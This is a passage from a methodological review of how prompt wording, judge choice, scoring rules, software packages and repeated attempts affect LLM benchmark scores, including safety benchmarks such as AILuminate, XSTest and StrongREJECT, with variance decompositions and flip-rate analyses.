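A component with a small share of the variance can dominate the error in an average score, because averaging divides each component by the number of questions or wordings sampled. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large multiple-choice exam for language models. In Messing's supporting information, differences among MMLU questions account for 43.4% of the variance of a single answer's score, and prompt wording accounts for 0.5%. With 1,000 questions and one wording, the item term is 43.4/1,000 = 0.043 and the prompt term is 0.5/1 = 0.5, about twelve times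 as large. With one wording, the two terms are equal at about 87 questions.

Estimating a facet's variance component requires data in which that facet varies, so an evaluation with only one prompt wording cannot be used to measure how much wording matters. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls. To check this advice, Messing compared a pilot of 4,050 calls, which cost $16, with a $75 experiment of 54,000 calls on ratings of political slant. The pilot identified the same largest components. Its projection of the error variance was within 6% of the full result for one scoring format and about 26% too low for the other. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a separate pilot might do worse.

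### The AILuminate experiment

Messing applied the model to AILuminate while employed by MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark. The experiment gave 36 demonstration prompts to each of four target models: Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Removing three refusals left 141 prompt–response pairs. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every pair as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging prompt and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. This took 141 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 calls, and 94% of the labels were "safe".

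Disagreement among judges about particular responses (the interaction between item and judge) was the largest source of variance in a single label, at 44%. Residual noise contributed 28% and differences among items 18%. No term involving prompt wording or temperature reached 5%.

The main text of the paper instead divides the variance of the final average, where the judges' overall strictness contributes the most, at 43.8%. Items within a hazard category contribute 20.8%, the item–judge interaction 16.7% and the wording–judge interaction 12.4%. The two figures of about 44% describe different components of different totals. Averaging divides the strictness component by only 3, the number of judges, but divides the item–judge component by 141 × 3 = 423. Before those divisions, in a single label, the item–judge component is about 54 times the strictness component, which accounts for less than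 1% of the variance.

The same arithmetic gives the error of other designs. The next table scales variances so that the variance of the full experiment's average is 100. It omits the small components, which account for the remaining 6.3.

| Component | Full experiment | 141 items, 1 wording, 1 judge | 10,000 items, 1 wording, 1 judge | 141 items, 3 wordings, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge strictness | 43.8 | 131.4 | 131.4 | 43.8 |
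| Items | 20.8 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 | 50.1 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Wording × judge | 12.4 | 186.0 | 186.0 | 20.7 |
| Sum | 93.7 | 388.3 | 318.4 | 102.0 |

The standard error is proportional to the square root of the sum. Going from 141 to 10,000 items with one judge and one wording lowers it by only about 9%. Keeping the 141 items but using three judges and three wordings takes nine times as many calls and lowers it by 49%, the same reduction that Messing reports. The full experiment takes 120 times as many calls as the smallest design and lowers the standard error by only about another 5%.

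Wording had almost no effect on average across the three judges, unlike in Zhang's results with judge prompts. But it made some judges stricter relative to others, and this interaction between judge and wording is the largest term in the table when only one judge and one wording are used.

Messing also tested the intervals from the projection formula by treating each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature in turn as the only one an evaluator had run. These intervals contained the average of the whole experiment for 93% of the combinations, compared with the 80% mentioned earlier for the usual interval. Both kinds of interval allow for sampling error from items, but the test involved none because every combination used the same 141 responses as the overall average. With a fresh set of responses, the usual interval would probably have had coverage below 80%.

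### What the shares depend on

Whether the judges' strictness counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Messing models the judges as fixed but includes σ²λ/M in the projection, as though the judges were a sample. The intervals are therefore too wide for an evaluator who wants only the average verdict of these three judges, and in simulations they covered the target 99% to 100% of the time.

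Including the strictness term also changes which single improvement is best. In the supporting information's projection, which omits the term, it is doubling the number of items, which cuts the variance by 38.7%. In the main text's projection, which includes the term, adding judges helps most. The projection with the term is better suited to a published safety score that other evaluators are likely to check with different judges, while the one without it suits a benchmark whose rules specify the panel.

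Three judges are also very few to estimate a variance from. If they were random draws from a normal population, the 95% interval for the true variance in strictness would run from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate. Messing repeated the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the judge terms' combined share, 73% with all three judges, ranged from 68% to 83%. No single judge was responsible for the result, but this check can't show how other judges would behave.

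A more direct test had nine judges, in three sets of three, label the same 24 items. The item–judge interaction made up 24% of single-label variance for the original judges, 28% for three open-weight models and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement does not come from mixing strong and weak judges. The result is evidence for that conclusion, but the 61% figure is less certain. If about 94% of these items were clearly safe, as in the main experiment, one or two borderline responses could account for much of the increase.

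The shares also depend on the scale of measurement. The main analysis codes a safe label as 1 and an unsafe label as 0 and models these numbers directly. A common alternative for yes-or-no data is the logit scale, on which a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.2, while a rise from 94% to 99% is a step of 1.8. Differences near the extremes therefore count for more, and most AILuminate labels lie near an extreme. When Messing refitted the model on the logit scale, the item–judge share rose from 44% to 87% and the residual share fell from 28% to 2%.

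These figures imply that item–judge effects have a standard deviation of roughly 12 or 13 logits. A standard deviation this large would be expected if each judge nearly always repeats its own verdict on a given response and the judges disagree on a few responses. Both analyses rank the item–judge interaction first, so the ranking is better supported than either percentage.

Changing the scoring format can even change which source contributes the most variance. Messing had three judges assess political slant in 150 items, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two responses. With ratings, differences among items made up 72% of the variance. With pairwise choices, residual noise contributed 31%, the item–judge interaction 30% and the judges' overall tendencies 21%. Those tendencies varied widely. Depending on the configuration, one judge chose the first response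 5% to 15% of the time and another chose it 55% to 71% of the time. Relying on one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the average by 23% with ratings and by 101% with pairwise choices. The questions also differed somewhat between the two formats, so the contrast is not due to the format alone.

### Checks against an answer key and human labels

MMLU has an answer key, so scoring it requires no judge. In the main text, Messing analyses 200 questions, three target models and four prompt wordings. Differences among questions in the same category contribute 72% of the variance of the average, and all the terms involving wording together contribute 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

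A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before they gave an answer. Messing excludes it because the model assumes that all wordings set the same task and answer format. Including it and counting the truncated responses as wrong would raise the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but whether to include this faulty prompt affects the result more than the choice among the other four.

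Messing then used simulated evaluations to compare three ways of allocating a fixed number of calls: asking each question three times, using every call on a new question, and following the projection formula. The formula favoured new questions until the pool ran out, then additional wordings. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the formula's allocation at every budget. Always adding new questions stopped reducing the error once the pool ran out, and at the largest budgets the error was about twice the formula's.

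Messing sorted the 50 human-labelled responses about political institutions by how much the automated label varied across configurations. The automated labels matched the human majority every time in the most stable third, 79% of the time in the middle third and 55% of the time in the least stable third. The groups are small, but the drop is steep enough to suggest having people review the responses on which configurations disagree.

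Messing ran a larger test, using three judges with five wordings on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, the average over judges and wordings agreed with the human vote 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. When the judges chose between the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

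With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval covered its target 78% of the time, while the projected interval did so at least 95% of the time. The target was the average verdict of the same judges and wordings, so the result supports the error formula but does not show that the judges agree with people. Messing also uses this data to simulate selective reporting.

Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error, and the models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of expert observers. Combining the models made the match with pupils' learning worse, even when the vote had to be unanimous.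 In a variance analysis of the ratings alone, the models' agreement would have looked like precision.

### When the target model is the object of measurement

The AILuminate analysis pools responses from four target models to estimate one average. An evaluator comparing the safety of two models needs to divide the variance differently. The judges' overall strictness is the largest component of error in the AILuminate average, but it cancels in the difference between two models' scores if the same judges score both models on the same prompts.

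A judge that is lenient towards one model's style of answer is a more serious problem. Messing's model has no term for this, as the paper acknowledges. The leniency would appear as item–judge disagreement, which the formula divides by the number of items. But if the judge is lenient on every response from that model, adding items will not average the leniency away.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes this interaction central by treating the evaluated system as the object of measurement. The error in comparing systems is

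σ²δ = σ²si/nᵢ + σ²sj/nⱼ + σ²sij/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²e/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where s stands for systems, i for items, j for judges and e for the remaining noise, and nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in the final scores that comes from real differences among systems:

Eρ² = σ²s/(σ²s + σ²δ)

By convention, researchers often require a value of at least 0.8. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also reports a reliability coefficient. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term disappears except σ²sj, so the coefficient can never exceed

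σ²s/(σ²s + σ²sj)

This limit follows from the algebra for any benchmark that uses a single judge, but its value has to be estimated from data. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of general chat quality, not safety. The judgments covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), with nine judges, three repeats and scores from 0 to 5. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand caught the fault by checking each response's identifier.

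The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old model and a duplicate of another judge. The table also gives the limits for the six current models alone, which Anand treats as the main result.

| Items | Limit with one judge (nine-judge data) | Limit with one judge (six-judge data) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Items Anand selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |
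| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

No set of items can reach 0.8 with one judge in the nine-judge data, whereas in the six-judge data only MT-Bench falls short, and only slightly. Anyone who calls a benchmark reliable therefore needs to specify for which judges.

Anand advises evaluators to add judges before items, and reports that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach 0.8 with 30 items in the nine-judge data. That figure is high partly because there are only 30 items. The interaction between systems and items is not divided by nⱼ, so adding judges cannot reduce it. From the components Anand reports, even an unlimited panel would reach only about 0.82 with 30 items, while five judges with about 70 items would reach 0.8 with fewer than half as many judgments as the 25-judge design. Anand's search for the most efficient designs also supports adding items: for MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls is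 30 items and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 is 108 items and ten judges. A single repeat was best for every number of calls tested.

The same error term sets the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can detect, about 1.96 × √(2σ²δ). On MT-Bench with one judge, this difference is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. Anand found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale, and all were below this threshold. The comparison may be too harsh because it uses the average disagreement across 42 varied systems, and judges may treat two versions of one model more alike.

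Changing how judges score can raise the limit without adding judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers. On matched data from eight judges, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to choose between each system's answer and one from a fixed baseline model raised the limit to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. This estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges, but even the bottom of its interval is well above both MT-Bench limits.

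This result seems to conflict with Messing's finding that pairwise choices increase disagreement among judges, partly because the two analyses count different things as error. Messing estimates an overall average, so one judge's habit of choosing the second response shifts the result. Anand compares systems and averages over both orders of presentation, so a habit that affects all systems equally cancels out. The order still matters if the evaluator does not balance it, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The tasks also differed, and judges may find it easier to agree on which answer is better than on which is more conservative.

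The coefficient also depends on which systems the evaluator compares, because similar systems make σ²s small. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences among systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four item sets. Treating the 14 models as the objects of measurement, rather than the 42 combinations of model and prompt, lowered the MT-Bench limit from 0.600 to 0.404. A safety benchmark on which nearly every model gives safe answers would have the same problem, because even slight judge favouritism could exceed the differences the benchmark is meant to detect.

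## Prompt templates, scoring rules and evaluation software

The AILuminate experiment held the target models' responses fixed and varied only how judges labelled them. Evaluators also choose the wording around each item, the number of example answers in the prompt, and the temperature, all of which affect the responses themselves. They need a rule for turning the model's output into an answer, and a software package that sets many smaller details.

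### How wording, examples and temperature act on a score

A *prompt template* is the fixed text around every item. One template might add only the word "Answer:", while another tells the model that it is a careful and honest assistant. A language model predicts its reply from the whole prompt, so these words change the probability of each possible reply even when a person would consider the templates equivalent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues used 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking. Both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and their models are now several generations old.

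Example answers (*few-shot* examples) show the model what form its answer should take. They can also introduce a bias. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the mix of labels among the examples affects the score.

Temperature acts on the raw score zᵢ, called a *logit*, that the model gives each possible token i. At temperature T the software draws that token with probability

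pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model's reply can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance, and that at temperature 1 the model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. At temperature 0.7 it complies 4.2% of the time, at 0.3 only 0.07% of the time, and under greedy decoding never. A benchmark run with greedy decoding would therefore record a 100% refusal rate for a request that the same model complies with 10% of the time in a product running at temperature 1.

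*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this on real refusals. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label differed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. But full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the responses were less coherent.

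The effect of temperature also depends on the requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, while none of 15 requests about self-harm were. Changing the temperature would hardly affect the results of a benchmark made up of clear-cut requests.

### Reading text and comparing probabilities

Evaluation software commonly uses one of two methods to determine which option a model chooses in a multiple-choice question. In *text scoring*, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer. In *probability scoring*, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and records the most probable one, without having the model write a reply.

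Probability scoring made sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often impossible to interpret (*Look at the Text*, 2024). Instruction-tuned models can usually state an answer, so much of the original reason for the method no longer applies.

Text scoring measures what a user would see, including refusals, hedged replies and answers in an unexpected form, while probability scoring measures a preference among the options supplied, even if the model would have chosen none of them. If a model would begin its reply with "I", as in "I can't answer that", 96% of the time, with "B" 3% of the time and with "A" 1% of the time, probability scoring records B and text scoring records a refusal. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, and raised particular doubts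 about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers were. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that templates influenced the logits more than the questions did, which may explain this sensitivity.

Probability scoring involves further choices, such as whether to score the option's letter or its full text. Long answers have low total probability because each token multiplies it by a factor below 1. Suppose "Yes" has a log probability of −2, and "No, that is a common myth" has seven tokens at −1 each. The total favours "Yes" (−2 against −7), but the average per token favours the longer answer (−1 against −2). Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried correcting for how probable each option was without the question. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the models that performed worst overall.

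On the MMLU exam, Madaan and colleagues compared scoring the letter of each answer, with all the options shown, with scoring its text, with no options shown. Llama 3 70B got 78.7% by letter and 60.6% by text. Small models that they trained from scratch did better by text, with 37.5%, than by letter, with 25.9%, which is about what guessing would give. Scores from the two formats still had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. Those models ranged from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, and the correlation over so wide a range can be high even if the two formats rank many models of similar ability in a different order.

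### The SafetyRepro grid

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied all of these choices together. It tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech, and CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of paired sentences to detect social stereotypes. It calls all five benchmarks "alignment-related" rather than safety benchmarks, because none involves jailbreaks or long conversations.

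The grid has four templates (a bare question, a role description, detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step), three sampling settings (greedy, temperature 0.3 and temperature 0.7), and zero, three or five example answers. Text scoring has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Probability scoring doesn't sample tokens, so temperature doesn't apply and it has only 4 × 3 = 12. Four benchmarks use both scoring methods, while CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring. Across three models, this gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration. Each score at a temperature above zero is an average over five seeds.

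Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across configurations, and changing only the scoring method moved it by up to 46.8 points. On XSTest, each model's score varied by about 40 points. Some of this variation probably comes from configurations that had broken down, since all three models have exactly the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both XSTest and ToxiGen. It is more likely that the models, or the scoring program, gave nearly every item the same label than that three different models performed equally poorly.

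To study comparisons, Li and colleagues count the configurations in which model A scores higher than model B (N₊) and those in which it scores lower (N₋). With |C| configurations in the envelope, the *flip rate* is

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

The rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations that rank the two in the opposite order from the majority. It is 0 if every configuration gives the same order, and it can't exceed 0.5. On TruthfulQA, the highest rate for any pair was 0.479, or 23 of 48 configurations. Two evaluators who each picked a configuration at random would rank that pair in opposite orders about half the time.

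The next table gives the highest flip rate on each benchmark and, in brackets, how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred. The core settings leave out the step-by-step template and temperature 0.7, which Li and colleagues class as stress options.

| Benchmark | Text scoring only | Probability scoring only | Both | Both, core settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.361 (4) | 0 (1) | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) |
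| BBQ | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) |
| ToxiGen | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) |
| XSTest | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) |
| CrowS-Pairs | not possible | 0.250 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0 (2) |

Mixing the scoring methods explains part of the TruthfulQA result. Probability scoring put the models in the same order in all 12 configurations. The figures are consistent with one pair in which text scoring favours the first model by 23 configurations to 13 and probability scoring favours the second by 12 to 0, giving the second a total lead of 25 to 23. An evaluator using only text scoring would then face a flip rate of 0.361. On ToxiGen and XSTest, text scoring alone gives a slightly higher flip rate than the full grid, so combining the methods does not explain the unstable order there.

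On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing a configuration. This only requires each order to occur in at least one of the 48 configurations, and one order occurs only at temperature 0.7. The flip rate of 0.292 is more informative. It means that the result for any pair of models differed from the pair's majority verdict in at most 14 configurations.

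Li and colleagues also split the variance in the text-scoring results by source. Interactions between factors accounted for the largest share on every benchmark, 41% to 54%. The main effects of template, sampling and examples together exceeded the main effect of the model on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, but not on TruthfulQA. With interactions this large, changing one setting at a time would miss much of the variation.

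For a regulator or buyer with a pass mark, a second measure is the chance that two different configurations give different verdicts on one model. If a fraction p of n configurations reach the threshold, this pass/fail flip rate is

2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

The rate depends heavily on where the pass mark falls within a model's range of scores. Mistral reached 50% on TruthfulQA in 24 of 48 configurations, so with a pass mark of 50% its rate is (96/47) × 0.25 = 51.1%, the maximum for 48 configurations. With a pass mark of 70% its rate is zero, because it failed in every configuration. On XSTest, all three models always passed at 50%, so their rates were zero, but at 70% the rates ranged from 8.2% for Mistral to 22.3% for Yi.

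### How far the flips can be trusted

The flip rate counts a lead of one item out of 295 the same as a lead of 30 points. If two models scored about 55% on separate samples of 295 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 8 points either way. Li and colleagues gave every model the same items, which narrows the interval, but two equally good models could still have a high flip rate.

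Scores for four TruthfulQA configurations moved by a median of 1.5 points across three random subsets, each containing 80% of the items, and the order of the models never changed. These subsets overlap heavily, so a new set of questions would move the scores more. With the bare template and text scoring, Yi came first and Qwen last, and at least 15 points separated each model from the next. With the same template and probability scoring, Mistral came first and Yi last, and most of the gaps were smaller. Yi's lead under text scoring is well beyond sampling error, but Mistral's lead under probability scoring may not be.

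Some of the templates may also differ in content. As printed in the paper, the two shorter templates have no slot for the answer options, while the two longer ones do. If the shorter prompts really omitted the options, the model answered open questions with those templates and multiple-choice questions with the longer ones, so the task changed as well as the wording.

Software bugs can affect results as much as deliberate choices do. An audit of the code behind an earlier version of the results found eight bugs. The most serious bug cut off the end of long prompts, so prompts with several examples were sometimes missing the question. After the fixes, individual scores changed by up to 51 points, although the average change for each number of examples was under 2 points.

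The models ran with weights compressed to the 4-bit format NF4 to fit on a consumer graphics card. Li and colleagues repeated 54 cases at 16-bit precision. The median change was 1.7 points, and the order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest change was 20.7 points, for Yi on XSTest. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain most of the flips, but the check used only two templates, with greedy decoding and no examples in the prompt.

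The flip rates come from three small models, one fixed set of items per benchmark, one draw of example answers and a range of settings that Li and colleagues chose by hand. The rates show that reversals happen under ordinary settings, but they don't estimate how often reversals occur among larger models or across the settings that evaluators use.

### The same settings in three software packages

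Reporting every setting may not make a score reproducible, because packages implement the same benchmark differently. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B at 16-bit precision through EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a version of Stanford's HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Each run used greedy decoding, no example answers, 300 items and the same random seed.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Span |
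|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, HELM uses its own joint multiple-choice format, and Inspect compares the letters A to D. The packages also add different text around the question and apply different chat templates. They may not draw the same 300 items either, although sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than 20 points. Separating these causes would require rewriting the task definitions inside each package, which Li and colleagues did not do.

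Madaan and colleagues found an 18-point gap between scoring letters and scoring answer text, so the choice of what to score can produce a difference of this size. That choice is plausibly the main cause of the difference on TruthfulQA, where the package that scores letters gave the highest result and the one that scores full answers gave the lowest, but the experiment can't confirm this.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own pipeline with HELM's published scores on 14 benchmarks, using three models that appear in both. Its rule was to exclude a benchmark if the two pipelines ranked the models differently. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on the four excluded benchmarks and 0.74 on the other ten. The rule itself guarantees some of that difference, and correlations based on three models are very coarse. The model outputs are better evidence, because they showed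 that failure to follow the required answer format, rather than lack of ability, drove the scores on the excluded benchmarks.

### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring

A model can give the right answer in the wrong format, and a template that makes this more common will lower the score without making the model less able. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 paraphrased templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. When the model wrote its answer and a judge model compared it with the correct one, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage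 point across templates.

The ranking of models became more stable too. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At 0.50, the rankings on GPQA Diamond can still differ considerably between templates. On MATH, the correlation was 0.96 whether the judge or a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions scored the answers, so a careful parser can be enough.

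Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. On about a quarter of the questions overall, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, though these differences mostly cancelled out in the average. They matter more for a safety test in which a single harmful answer counts as a failure than for an accuracy score.

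These results are stronger evidence against probability scoring than against text scoring. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues replaced probabilities with written answers and a judge, so they did not measure the effect of strict text matching. SafetyRepro provides some evidence on that effect. Its program found a label in nearly every reply on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but text scoring still produced flip rates of 0.361 and 0.250, so missing labels can't explain those flips. Wrongly extracted labels could, and Li and colleagues list a manual check of the parser as future work. With the step-by-step template, the program found a label in as few as 48% of replies on ToxiGen and 60% on XSTest. Removing every configuration in which any model fell below 95% hardly changed the flip rates, and all six orders still occurred on XSTest.

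An evaluator can test for this by scoring stored responses twice, once with a strict rule and once with a lenient one. A large gap between the two scores shows that formatting is affecting the result. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, began with a rule that gave zero to any response without a correctly tagged answer letter. It then added fallbacks, such as accepting a bare letter or a phrase like "the answer is B", and recorded how many of each model's responses each rule caught. Replacing the rules with a judge also deals with formatting, but makes the score depend on the judge's prompt, as in Zhang's study.

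### Whether sensitivity fades as models master a task

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models are sensitive mainly on tasks they perform poorly on. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets under 24 configurations, varying the temperature and the prompt's wording, examples and stray characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 outputs agreed. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

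Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is always right gives the same answer in every configuration. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model would agree with itself if its success in each configuration were independent. On IMDB, where models decide whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97%. Independent success would have produced agreement on 33% to 54% of questions, but the models agreed with themselves on 81% to 94%. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the agreement. For example, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

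SafetyRepro includes a small test of the same idea. Li and colleagues ran larger versions of two of their models in four configurations, combining two templates with both scoring methods. The table shows how much the scores varied, in points.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Yi 9B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
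| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |

The published spreads imply that the larger models averaged 83% to 87% on XSTest and ToxiGen, where the swing in scores shrank, and 55% to 66% on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where it didn't. This fits the idea that sensitivity falls as models get better at a benchmark. But one of the scoring methods could be causing the low averages, in which case a larger model would not remove the disagreement between the methods.

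*Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that newer models are still sensitive to prompt changes. Its tests included commercial models, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out because of cost. Changing the input without changing its meaning lowered performance by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. Sensitivity also varies between models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured 50 open models with its own index and found values from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for Mistral-7B.

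The datasets in the mastery study have correct answers, and none of its configurations was an attack on the model's safeguards. Larsen's results suggest that something similar holds for plain harmful requests. Labels were stable on self-harm, where the models' training is probably clear, but unstable on copyright, where people disagree about what counts as harm. A benchmark's average could therefore be stable even if its results on borderline requests are unpredictable.

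A steady score does not guarantee a steady ranking. In SafetyRepro, the three small models averaged 76% to 81% on ToxiGen, and the differences among them accounted for only 1.8% of the variance under text scoring. When gaps are that narrow, a shift of a few points can change the models' order if it affects one more than another. Similarly, in Zhang's study of judge prompts, the safest and least safe models kept their places, and the reversals were concentrated among the models in between.

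## Attempts, token limits and computing resources

Evaluators also choose how many times to send each request, how long a response can run, how many tokens an agent can use on a task and how much memory its computer has. Higher settings usually raise the measured success rate. In a safety test, success often means a harmful response or a dangerous capability, so low settings tend to make the model look safer.

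### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability p each time someone sends it, and the tries are independent. The model refuses one try with probability 1 − p and all k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2%, this is 2% for one try, 18.3% for 10 and 86.7% for 100.

Models with the same benchmark average can have different compliance rates on individual requests. The table compares two models that average 2%. One has a 2% chance of complying with each request, and the other complies half the time with 4% of requests and never with the rest. The last column shows a model that never complies, tested with a judge that wrongly labels 1% of its responses harmful.

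| Tries | Every request at 2% | 4% of requests at 50%, the rest at zero | No compliance, judge wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 63.4% |

When requests differ in their success rates, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of requests that succeed at least once. Larsen's refusal data suggest that the rates differ a great deal. Only 454 of about 3,500 combinations of request and model produced full compliance in any of 20 responses. Among those 454, Larsen found that the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was 2. However, a combination with a 2% chance of compliance per response would comply at least once in 20 responses only about a third of the time, so many of the remaining combinations may also succeed, but rarely.

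Attempts can also affect one another. Under greedy decoding, a second attempt mostly repeats the first. Someone who rewords a request after each refusal may get better at rewording it. A provider may also notice a run of similar requests and block them.

Comparing a one-try result with a many-try result can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on each try, for any request, model A has a 2% chance of complying and model B has a 10% chance. If one paper gives A ten tries and another gives B one, A scores 18.3% and B scores 10%, so A looks less safe. With ten tries, B would score 65.1%. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should report one-try and many-try results separately. They also want many-try results to account for the judge's false positives, since each extra response is another chance for one.

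### What Beyer and colleagues measured

That argument is part of a wider critique of safety evaluation that covers datasets, attack algorithms and scoring. Beyer and colleagues measured some of the problems themselves and used earlier work to argue that others exist.

Beyer and colleagues used counts read off a published chart to recheck OpenAI's claim that its model o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On XSTest, o1 answered 232 of 250 safe prompts and Claude answered 222, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.12). On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, o1 scored 87.5% and Claude 78.9% under automated grading (p ≈ 0.004), but human graders put the two models at 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall claim because larger internal datasets supported it, but the public datasets alone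 would not have been enough to support it.

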